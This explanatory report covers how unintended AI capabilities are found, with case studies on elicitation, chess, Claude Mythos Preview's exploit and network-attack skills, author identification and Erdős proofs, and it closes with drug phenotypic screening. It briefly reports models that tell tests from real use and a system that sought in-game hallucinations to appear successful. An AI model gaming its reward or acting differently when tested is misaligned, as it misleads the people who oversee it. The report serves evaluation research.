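# Finding unintended capabilities in AI models before and after release

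## What is a latent capability?

A latent capability is something an AI model can do but that neither ordinary use nor the tests run so far have shown. Users of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have sometimes discovered such abilities months or years after release. Repeating a prompt can reveal such an ability. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave several models a list of 50 names and asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, answered correctly 21.33% of the time. When they entered the whole prompt twice, list and question together, its accuracy rose to 97.33%.

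Nothing in the model had changed. The jump probably comes from the way these models process text. They take it in order, as a string of short chunks, and each chunk can draw only on the chunks before it. If the prompt appears once, the model processes the names before it has seen the question, but a second copy lets it process them again with the question available. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so extra length alone does not explain the gain. The trick matters less now. The tests date from early 2025, and when the researchers let models reason step by step, repetition made no significant difference in 22 of 28 comparisons. Still, anyone who had tested Flash-Lite only in the ordinary way would have wrongly concluded that it could not find the 25th name on a list.

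### What counts as being able

A capability is a task a model can perform under some feasible way of using it, whether or not it normally does so. It is latent until someone's use or testing reveals it. It is unintended if the developer neither aimed for it in training nor anticipated it. A latent capability can be intended, as when a developer trains for a skill but fails to bring it out in tests, and some unintended capabilities are obvious on the first day. Elicitation is trying to bring a capability out through prompts, repeated attempts, tools, computing time or further training. One of the simplest methods is to paste a prompt in twice.

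This definition depends heavily on what counts as "some feasible way". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) suggest that most practitioners already take a model to be capable of a task if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions, such as a particular wording, setting or piece of surrounding software. They compare this with a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and keeps that skill even when the light is poor. But they think this view is too permissive. If a model is instructed to answer 57 to every question and is then asked for 23 plus 34, its answer will be correct but won't be evidence that it can add. They propose instead that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", a word they define in a technical sense. Because a success may owe more to the prompt than to the model, a first positive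 result needs to be confirmed with other inputs and wordings.

Whether a model has a capability depends partly on how reliably it must succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each task came in four variants, and the paper estimated how models would do over four attempts at each. For the five best models, the chance of at least one success in the 16 attempts was 100%, while the chance of succeeding on all 16 averaged 85.8%. So these models can do every kind of task on the exam if one success is enough, but they fall well short if they must succeed every time.

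*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as practically impossible for a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%, a threshold based on seeing no success in 128 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of 128 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^128, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.023. A model with a true success rate of 1% would therefore show no success in 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time. Yet someone who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. If attempts take little effort and a success is easy to recognise, a 1% success rate counts as a capability. Harding and Sharadin similarly allow that, for harmful outputs, a single situation in which the model produces them may be cause for concern.

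It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a capability was unintended. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, called "strikingly capable" at computer security. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that explicit reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, explains much of the gain, but companies usually disclose too little about training for outsiders to check this. Even if the news report is right, "unintended" fits only loosely. A model that gets better at writing code will probably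 get better at finding flaws in it, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had been tracking this skill in AI models since 2023. The kind of skill could therefore hardly have come as a surprise, though the size of the jump may have.

### Aids and tendencies

An ability that a model already has is different from one it would gain from something new, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a model cannot name the winner of yesterday's election until someone connects it to a search engine. The model could already read and summarise, but the fact came from the web, so the ability to name the winner belongs to the combined system. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes what a system has stored from "assistance", a change in the input that makes a task easier while the system's own state stays fixed. By that definition, the second copy of the list of names was also assistance,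 but it contained no information that the first copy lacked. A better test seems to be whether the aid contains the answer or the skill, because if it does not, the model must have supplied it.

Further training makes latent capabilities harder to distinguish from new ones, because training can teach a skill as well as uncover one. A few dozen examples of the desired answer format cannot contain much chemistry, so if they turn a model that fails chemistry questions into one that passes, the chemistry was probably there before. A million worked chemistry problems could teach the chemistry itself, and there is no sharp boundary between the two cases. More training also does not always bring out more of what a model can do. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found that commercial post-training did not make full use of the ability of pretrained models on one task where they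 far exceed people. A developer worried about misuse also needs to consider what the model could do with added tools. If an outsider can easily add the missing tool, the combined system poses the hazard regardless of where the skill came from.

A capability is what a model can do when someone directs it to, whereas a tendency, or propensity, is what it usually does without such direction. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) quotes a definition of propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behavior", such as biases or personality-like traits. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview showed a capability. The model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks after the testers had explicitly directed it to and given it network access, so the tests don't show how often it would do anything similar unasked. The difference also appears with harmless material. In *Learned but Not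 Expressed* (2026), three models produced solutions that break ordinary cause and effect, such as supernatural ones, in 80 to 87% of trials when the prompt explicitly asked for them. In the main study, which used standard prompts for stories and problem-solving, the same models did not express their knowledge of such solutions.

Capabilities and propensities call for different mathematics. In the usual statistical model of a test, the chance of success rises with ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) instead models success at a task as most likely when a propensity falls within a certain range. For example, a task may call for some caution, and an AI model can fail it by being too reckless or too timid. When the upper limit of the range has no effect, the formula reduces to the usual one for capability.

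Confusing what a model can do with what it tends to do leads to mistakes about both. A chatbot that always declines to write malicious software may still be able to write it, and a model that can deceive when told to may seldom do so. This report is about capability, but tendencies make it harder to measure, because a model that habitually refuses or gives short, careless answers will look less able than it is.

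### Why a developer may not know

Ordinary software does what its programmers wrote, whereas a language model is trained for a much more general goal, typically predicting the next word across an enormous and varied body of text. This training favours any skill that helps to predict the next line of a chess commentary, a proof or a recipe, and nobody has to choose those skills individually. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to guide, uses the term "emergent capabilities" for those that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up.

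A developer cannot test for every capability afterwards, because there is no complete list of what to test. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 chunks of text can receive 10^50 different inputs just ten chunks long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to try. Harding and Sharadin point out that most capabilities of interest have no benchmark, meaning a standard set of questions with a scoring rule. Some probably never will, such as making discoveries that people have not made, writing poems whose beauty is a matter of taste, performing tasks too dangerous to test directly, or organising one particular user's calendar.

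Most testing is targeted evaluation, in which testers look for a capability that somebody specified in advance. AISI's computer security tests, for example, moved from questions in a chat window to contests in breaking into practice systems, and then to simulated multi-step attacks, as models outgrew the easier tests. Targeted evaluations produce results that are comparable across models, but somebody must first think of the capability. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes what such tests miss as "unknown unknowns", things the makers of a benchmark did not think to include.

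Open-ended search looks for capabilities without naming one in advance. Lu and colleagues have one model invent tasks for another and keep the tasks that differ from earlier ones. Human red-teamers do something similar when they look for weaknesses or possible misuse, though a red team may also have a narrow brief. The drawback is that the results depend heavily on who searches and how. Bengio and colleagues list the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools among the things that change what a red team finds.

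The two kinds of testing inform each other. Kelly and colleagues began their exam by collecting social-media posts in which users showed off elementary mistakes by new models. The users had found these mistakes without a plan. To make a fixed test, the researchers sorted the mistakes into categories and wrote new questions for each. A surprising ability can also be turned into a fixed test, but only after somebody has noticed it.

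### The life of a model

The capabilities that testers can find depend on when they test. Developers first spend weeks or months pretraining a model on a vast collection of text and often images or sound. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in a particular way. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and reinforcement learning, and teach it to refuse certain requests. They usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. Then they build a system around it, with an interface, filters and perhaps tools such as web search. Someone who tests the finished chatbot is testing the model and these additions together, and a filter can hide capabilities of the underlying model.

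People may start using a model well before its general release. Anthropic reported that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data while only certain customers had access. An undiscovered ability can therefore matter inside a company before the public has access to the model.

Developers release models in two main ways. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and let people use it through an app or a programming interface, which allows the developer to monitor use, change the filters or withdraw access. Or it can publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall open weights, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where no one is monitoring. The form of release therefore affects which ways of using the model are feasible. People using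 an interface are mostly limited to prompts, tools and whatever else the developer permits, while anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model further if they can afford it.

The list also grows over time because users keep inventing techniques. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper showing how much better models do when prompted to work step by step came 19 months after the paper on the language model GPT-3.

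### Some terms from pharmacology

Drug researchers have faced a similar problem for much longer. A drug's target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that its designers want it to act on. An off-target effect is one that the drug has through other molecules. Diphenhydramine, an old allergy medicine, relieves sneezing and itching by blocking a receptor for histamine. It also has the off-target effect of drying the mouth, because it blocks receptors for another chemical messenger, acetylcholine. Unwanted effects can also come from the intended target. Diphenhydramine causes drowsiness mainly by blocking the same histamine receptor in the brain. Some people want that effect, so manufacturers also sell diphenhydramine as a sleep aid.

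Researchers look for such effects with assays, which are standard test procedures with a defined readout and controls. An assay might measure how strongly a compound binds to a receptor and compare the result with those for one substance known to bind and another known not to. An approved use is a purpose for which a regulator has accepted the evidence that a drug is safe and effective enough. A drug can be approved without anyone having identified all its other effects.

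A model resembles a compound in this respect, and a prompt with a scoring rule serves partly as an assay. The comparison is limited because a model's result can swing from 21% to 97% with the layout of the request, while a compound's structure stays the same whoever tests it. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which no compound can do.

The comparison raises two questions for a developer. How can they search for capabilities that nobody has named, on a finite budget and before other people find them? And how much should a search that finds nothing reassure them? Bengio and colleagues caution that failing to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, since red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have little access or few resources. More of the same testing may not help much either. A thousand more attempts with the single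 prompt would have measured Flash-Lite's score of 21% very precisely without revealing the 97%.

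## How have unintended capabilities come to light?

In July 2020, players of the text adventure game AI Dungeon discovered that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had introduced a few weeks earlier, could do arithmetic it had seemed unable to do. The game sent whatever a player typed to a language model and printed the model's continuation as the next part of the story. Some players soon lost interest in the story and used the game to question the model about other things. Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (2020), a blog post that month, published an email from a reader who had noticed this.

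### Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported that the model failed most multiplication problems when asked directly for the answer. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, early users, including game players, found that it could solve such problems if they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the calculation one step at a time, which nobody had predicted.

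Gwern offers a simple explanation of why writing out the steps helps. If a problem has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it gets the whole problem right with probability *p*^*n*. With five steps, a model that is 90% reliable at each step succeeds about 59% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable succeeds about 95% of the time. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, and a modest gain per step becomes a large gain overall. The model can also reread its own text, so it can keep intermediate results there. Gwern speculates that models did not write out steps by default because people seldom show their working in ordinary writing, which GPT-3 had learned to imitate.

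Early users could not always reproduce each other's results. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes an attempt to get GPT-3, through AI Dungeon, to explain how to add up a list and then carry out the parts of its own method. The attempt partly worked, but the user "almost quit several times" while looking for the right prompts. A reader who pasted in the same opening question got a muddled answer, and got similarly poor results with other players' most impressive examples. A sceptic in 2020 could reasonably have attributed the successes to luck, or mostly to the prompts rather than to GPT-3.

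Systematic evidence came about 18 months after the players' discovery. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) began each prompt with eight solved problems that showed the working, then tested models on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. In the paper's first version, posted on 28 January 2022, the score of a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 6.3% to 14.8%. In the final version, GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, and PaLM, a larger Google model, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

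The 47% figure for GPT-3 probably overstates the ability the players had found. It comes from a later version of the model, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further on data up to June 2021. The first version of the paper used an earlier GPT-3 and found results comparable to the 137-billion-parameter model's, which suggests a score nearer 15% than 47%. The original GPT-3 had the ability only weakly, and some of the later improvement came from the extra training.

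Wei and colleagues also tested whether the working itself mattered by asking the 137-billion-parameter model for only an equation before the answer, for a row of dots as long as the equation, or for the working after the answer. On GSM8K none of these beat the ordinary prompt, although the equation alone helped on easier sets of problems that take only one or two steps. Small models did not benefit from step-by-step prompts, and most of those with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse. A developer who had tried the technique on a small model first would probably have given up on it.

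Later in 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the solved examples were not essential. When they added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer, text-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of problems that still take several steps. On a test of common-sense questions, however, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

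OpenAI could have caught this before release by rerunning its arithmetic test with worked examples in the prompt. It had already measured arithmetic ability, but only in a format that left no room for intermediate steps. The result would still have depended on who wrote the examples. When Wei and colleagues tried to get models to reverse a list of five items, two of them could not write a prompt that worked despite their best efforts, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

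Matuschak takes the 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the Google paper as a sign that nobody may be able to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before its public release. That may be right, but the delay is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because the players found the technique within weeks. GPT-3 enthusiasts then discussed it widely on public forums for most of the remaining time, and several research groups later rediscovered it. A developer whose staff read those forums and tested what users reported could have known about it by the end of that summer.

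### Chess in a model that completes text

On 18 September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a piece of text instead of replying in a chat. Within four days, Carlini (2023) reported in *Playing chess with large language models* that people on the internet had found it played chess at roughly the level of a skilled human. Its chess rating was later measured at about 1750 Elo, a respectable standard for a club player. GPT-4, a stronger model in most other ways, could not finish a game against Carlini without making a few illegal moves.

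Carlini got each move from the new model by giving it the game record in standard notation, under a heading that named two world champions as the players, and asking for the next piece of text. A small program passed moves between the model and a chess website. The model made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. Memory of old games could not explain this, because many of the positions had never appeared online.

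The model's play still reflected its training on text. Carlini started one game with a joke opening, in which White brings out the king on the second move, and the model replied with the same terrible move for Black. People who play this opening are usually not serious, and their opponents often copy them, so the model's reply was a good prediction of what a person would play. Carlini also took chess puzzles and invented absurd but legal sequences of moves that led to the same positions. The model did only half as well on these. Carlini could not tell whether it was predicting the moves of the weak players that such a game implied or whether the strange moves disrupted its internal record of the board. In either case, someone who tested the model only with odd games would have underestimated its ability.

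This model might have played well when OpenAI's chat models played badly because it was trained on more or better chess games. Alternatively, training for chat might have erased the skill from the other models, or the chat format might only have concealed it. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, brings together evidence on all three explanations. According to an OpenAI research paper, GPT-4's training data included chess games in the standard notation, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. This could explain why no other company's models had yet shown any skill at chess. But it cannot explain the gap between OpenAI's own models, since GPT-4 was trained on these games and still played badly in chat.

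The best evidence on that gap came from the blogger Dynomight, who in November 2024 got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play chess almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two prompt changes that helped most were giving the model three examples of game records with suitable replies and having it repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one. GPT-4o had been available for six months by then, but nobody had publicly shown that it could play this well. Training for chat had therefore left most of the skill intact in GPT-4o, though it may have removed some.

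"Unintended" probably doesn't fully apply here. If the people who prepared GPT-4's data kept only games by strong players, someone at OpenAI cared about the quality of the chess. OpenAI may have expected some chess ability but not known how much the new model had, or not thought it worth announcing. A developer could have measured it in an afternoon by having the model continue game records against a chess program. Asking the chat models for a move in plain conversation would have missed most of it.

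### Security skills in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic itself discovered the computer security skills of Claude Mythos Preview before any general release, and Carlini and colleagues write that the company had not explicitly trained the model to have them. An experiment with the web browser Firefox shows most clearly how large the improvement was. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox, which the browser's makers then repaired. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could turn these flaws into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. Only a month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but that result was a poor guide to what the next model could do.

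Because Anthropic learned this before release, it could still decide who would get the model. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could start repairing important software before models with similar skills became widely available. OpenAI didn't have that choice with GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning, which outsiders found while already using the model.

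The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports external tests of the model. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended systems.

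The tests may also have understated the model's ability. Its performance was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit, and it failed to complete a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment. The institute cautioned that this failure did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in an ordinary office part of the network. In later tests, the version that Anthropic had given to its partners completed the whole exercise in three of ten attempts. The first result was therefore a poor guide to what the released version could do, although differences in both the model version and the institute's testing may have contributed to the change.

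Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assessed exploiting known flaws and finding new ones separately. For exploiting known flaws, it combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Some of the disagreement arose because people had tested an early, weaker version. Others had relied on benchmarks where the best models already scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

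The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations ran 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software on which people had already used several AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concludes that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models already were too. If so, part of what looked like a new skill in April 2026 was a latent capability of older models that nobody had paid to use on this scale.

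In this case, Anthropic's existing tests caught the capability. The company regularly ran its models on security tasks and had results from Opus 4.6 for comparison. It was looking for a specific skill that it already considered dangerous, so the case is a success for targeted evaluation but weaker evidence that a developer would notice a hazard it had not thought of.

### Two discoveries by users in 2026

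On 17 April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper announced that an AI model had passed one of her private tests. She gave each model about 1,000 words of her unpublished writing and asked who the author was. Models usually gave flattering wrong answers, but Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released days before, named her. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) describes how she ruled out the obvious explanation, that the system had access to information about its user. A friend got the same answer on another computer, and so did Piper when she used the programming interface without identifying details.

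Piper later described the finding in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, an article in The Argument, where she argued that about 150 words were now enough to identify an author. In a passage quoted in *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, she adds that the model also recognised her from text she wrote in high school and from genres in which she had never published. The model is therefore unlikely to have simply matched the topic to her usual subjects.

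Other people soon tried it, and Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, got the same result the next day, although he describes himself as one of the most minor writers on the internet. When he asked the model about himself in a separate chat, it replied that it knew nothing about him. A developer looking for this capability by asking the model about itself would therefore have got the wrong answer.

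Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports another success, with a passage from a 2019 book by one of its journalists. This is weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the book in training. Semafor also found that other models did worse, and that Claude could not identify people who had never published under their own names. The ability therefore seems to depend on having enough signed writing for comparison. A few successes with professional writers do not show how often it would work for anyone else.

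Anthropic has probably never deliberately trained a model to identify anonymous writers, though outsiders cannot be sure. But training a model to predict text may encourage this skill, because knowing who wrote the first half of an essay helps to predict the second. A developer could test for it by collecting unpublished writing from a few hundred volunteers, some well known and some not, and asking the model to name each writer. Piper had run a small version of this test on earlier models, which failed. Those failures are useful evidence that the ability was fairly new. Most accidental discoveries of a capability lack such evidence.

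A second discovery that month was in mathematics. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, gave GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released some weeks earlier, a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed about 60 years before. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the model produced a proof in response to a single prompt. Price did not know the problem's history. He often gave the model Erdős problems to see what it would produce, and he and a friend, Kevin Barreto, had begun by choosing them at random from a website.

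The problem concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. To score such a set, mathematicians add up 1/(*a* log *a*) for every number *a* in it. Erdős guessed that if a set contains only numbers above some threshold, the highest possible score approaches 1 as the threshold rises. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, had proved a related conjecture but got stuck on this one. According to Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, everyone who had worked on it began with the same standard steps. The model instead used a formula well known in neighbouring areas of mathematics that nobody had applied to this kind of question.

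The first output was so badly written that experts had to work out what it meant, and Tao and Lichtman later produced a shorter proof. Without someone to check the output, Price could not have known that it was right. The solution was also less surprising than some reports implied. OpenAI trains its models to do mathematics, so the general skill was intended, and Tao thought the problem may have been easier than people had assumed. But nobody knew the model could prove this particular theorem until Price asked. OpenAI could have found out by giving the model every open problem on the website, though it would also have needed experts or proof-checking software to tell which answers were correct.

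Models need more encouragement to solve some problems. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s and holds that almost any network of points and lines has a set of loops that together cover every line exactly twice. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the prompt had the model divide the work among up to 64 copies, told it not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, and asked it to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Many mathematicians have found that models try to avoid open problems by pointing out that people have failed to solve them. A short test with a plain prompt may therefore measure how readily a model gives up rather than what it can do. It is unclear how much each instruction contributed, and finding out would take repeated runs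 with parts of the prompt left out.

Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes Price's result alongside one from OpenAI a few weeks later, which disproved another Erdős conjecture. By then, amateurs and the developer were both working on Erdős's problems. The amateurs had far less computing power, but there were more of them and they could try whatever they liked.

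### The capabilities nobody has found

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how many latent capabilities a model has or how long they usually stay hidden, because they include only capabilities that somebody found, recognised and made public. Well-known stories of lucky discoveries in pharmacology have a similar bias, since they leave out useful effects that everyone missed.

The bias affects the delays as well. Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, so any capability that users had found in it by December must have taken less than eight months to find. A capability that takes three years to find cannot be on the list yet, and may never be if people stop using the model first. The short delays in the recent cases are therefore weak evidence that people now find capabilities faster. People are also more likely to publish some discoveries than others. Someone who finds that a chatbot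 can play chess may well write a blog post about it, but someone who finds a new way to commit fraud has a strong reason to keep it secret.

Larger collections have the same limitation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour from work by more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts by the scientists involved, and the rest come from interviews and publications. The paper focuses on surprises that arose during other work, so it leaves out most staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will behave badly. In a 2016 match of the board game Go, for example, the program AlphaGo made a move so unusual that onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake, but it helped to win the game. In another case, a system learned to seek out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game so that it would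 appear to have succeeded.

Many of these anecdotes describe unexpected ways of reaching a goal the researchers had set, and fewer describe entirely separate skills. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers mostly share such stories informally and seldom document them. Their collection is good evidence that surprises are common across many kinds of AI, but it can't be used to estimate how common, because nobody knows how many projects produced no surprise or produced one that went unnoticed.

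The right test is also much easier to name once a capability has come to light. In Carlini and colleagues' search for software flaws, the run in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in one operating system cost less than $50, but they could not have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings. Most of the tests in the table below would also have been cheap for a developer who already knew what to look for.

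| Capability | Who found it, and how | Time after release | Test that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 | AI Dungeon players and other early users, by writing dialogues that worked through a sum | Weeks; the Google paper came about 18 months after the players' discovery | The existing arithmetic test, with worked examples in the prompt |
| Chess in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Internet users, by giving it game records to continue | Four days at most | Games against a chess program, using standard notation |
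| Chess in GPT-4o | Dynomight, by adding examples and having the model repeat the moves | Six months | The same games, with several prompt formats |
| Exploiting software flaws in Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, in its own security tests | Before release | The tests Anthropic ran |
| Naming the author of unpublished text in Claude Opus 4.7 | Kelsey Piper, with a private test she had tried on earlier models | Days | Unpublished writing from volunteers, both well known and unknown |
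| Proving an open Erdős conjecture with GPT-5.4 Pro | Liam Price, by pasting in the problem | Weeks | A run through a list of open problems, with experts to check the proofs |

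## How does phenotypic screening find drugs without a known target?

For many diseases, nobody knows which molecule in the body, or target, a useful drug should act on. Researchers can still test compounds on living cells, tissues or animals and keep the ones that have a helpful effect. This is called phenotypic screening, after the phenotype, the observable traits of a cell or organism. In target-based screening, researchers instead pick one target that they think matters in the disease and test which compounds act on it.

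Phenotypic screening is older than target-based screening. According to Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022), in *Phenotypic Drug Discovery*, people historically discovered medicines by observing their effects on patients or on models of disease, and researchers shifted their attention to targets with the rise of molecular biology in the 1980s. Interest in phenotypic screening revived after 2011, when a count of recent drugs suggested that it had been more productive than the target-based approach. Researchers who use it don't need to know which molecule a drug acts on, but they usually still decide in advance what change in the cells they want to see.

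### From cells to hits

A laboratory first needs a living system that resembles the disease. Tumour-derived cell lines grow readily in a dish but often behave unlike the tissue in a patient. Patients' own cells and organoids (small three-dimensional clusters of cells that resemble an organ) may be closer to the disease, but both are harder to grow in bulk. Screening in animals is even slower. Vincent and colleagues describe a system that films mice and reduces the video to about 2,000 features. Researchers used it to profile 1,000 related compounds, whereas a screen in cells can cover hundreds of thousands.

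The readout has to reflect the disease and be quick to measure in thousands of samples. Vincent and colleagues recommend a signal that rises when a compound works, because a compound can lower many signals simply by poisoning the cells. *Recent advances in phenotypic drug discovery* (Swinney and Lee, 2020) reports two main principles for choosing the library of compounds: the compounds should be chemically diverse and easy for chemists to work with. Researchers have not settled which libraries are best.

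A robot then puts each compound into its own small well on a plastic plate, which may have 384 wells. Some wells are controls. Negative controls contain cells and solvent but no compound, and positive controls contain a substance that reliably produces the wanted effect. If no such substance exists, Bray and Carpenter (2017), in *Advanced Assay Development Guidelines for Image-Based High Content Screening and Analysis*, suggest producing the effect another way, such as by altering a gene. They also warn against choosing an unusually strong positive control, because it makes the assay look good without showing whether the assay can detect the weaker effects that real hits often have.

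A well's position on the plate also affects its results, partly because the outer wells dry out faster. Suppliers often leave only the first and last columns free for controls, so this edge effect can distort comparisons across the whole plate. Alternating positive and negative controls along those columns reduces the problem.

Laboratories usually test every compound at a single concentration, in duplicate, and count it as a hit if its signal passes a threshold. Bray and Carpenter advise putting more weight on avoiding false negatives than false positives at this stage, because retesting will remove false hits but nobody will retest a compound that the first round missed. Testing in triplicate would catch more of these compounds but raise reagent costs by 50%, which can determine whether a large screen happens.

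### Measuring the quality of an assay

Before screening a whole library, researchers check how well the assay separates its positive and negative controls. The most common measure is the Z′-factor:

Z′ = 1 − 3(sd_pos + sd_neg) / |mean_pos − mean_neg|

Here mean_pos and mean_neg are the average signals of the positive and negative controls, and sd_pos and sd_neg are their standard deviations, which measure how much the signal varies from well to well. Suppose the averages are 90 and 10 and both standard deviations are 4. Then Z′ = 1 − 3(4 + 4)/80 = 1 − 24/80 = 0.7.

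A Z′ of 0.7 means that the gap between the positive and negative ranges is 70% of the distance between the two averages. Almost all positive wells should lie within three standard deviations of their average, so above 78, and almost all negative wells should lie below 22, which leaves a gap of 56. Z′ would fall to 0.25 if both standard deviations were 10, and it would be negative if they were above about 13.3, because the two ranges would overlap.

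Laboratories disagree about what counts as a good score. Bray and Carpenter's table describes 0.5 or more as "excellent". Kraybill (2005), in *Quantitative Assay Evaluation and Optimization*, a guide for a Harvard screening facility, treats 0.5 as the minimum and 0.7 as the start of "good". The validation chapter of the Assay Guidance Manual, which also contains Bray and Carpenter's guidelines, accepts 0.4.

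Bar and Zweifach (2020) think that a strict Z′ cut-off of 0.5 probably prevents many useful phenotypic screens, since living cells vary more than purified proteins do. They simulated a library of 40,000 compounds, of which about half did nothing and only about 100 were strong, meaning that they reduced the signal by more than half. For each level of assay quality, Bar and Zweifach set the selection threshold so that 80% of the selected compounds were truly strong. An assay with a Z′ of 0.9 found about 99% of the strong compounds, compared with 84% at 0.5 and 58% at 0.1. These figures assume that the noise is the same at every signal level, and uneven noise made the low-scoring assays considerably worse. A screen that misses four in ten strong compounds may still be worth running if the disease is serious and no better assay exists.

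Pursuing a high Z′, which measures how well an assay's controls separate, can also make a screen worse. In an earlier screen, Bar and Zweifach wanted compounds that would stop an activating chemical from binding to its protein. They used a very high concentration of the activator to get Z′ above 0.5, and now suspect that this kept them from finding compounds that compete with it. Even an assay with a Z′ of 0.9 can measure something that has little to do with the disease.

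### Testing whether a hit is real

Many initial hits fail when retested. *Development of an assay pipeline for the discovery of novel small molecule inhibitors* describes a target-based search for compounds that block two related enzymes, but the checks are much the same after a phenotypic screen. The researchers obtained fresh samples of 377 initial hits and tested them at 11 doses. Of these, 215 worked again, but 44 of those worked only at the highest dose, which left 171 for further tests.

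Testing a compound at several doses shows how strong it is and whether any dose helps without doing too much harm. *A comprehensive pharmacological survey across heterogeneous patient-derived glioblastoma stem cell models* followed up 211 hits, or 5.5% of the compounds screened, in a search for drugs against glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The researchers bought the hits again from different suppliers to guard against faulty samples, then tested them at seven doses on both tumour cells and normal neural stem cells. A compound that kills both kinds at the same dose is unlikely to make a good drug.

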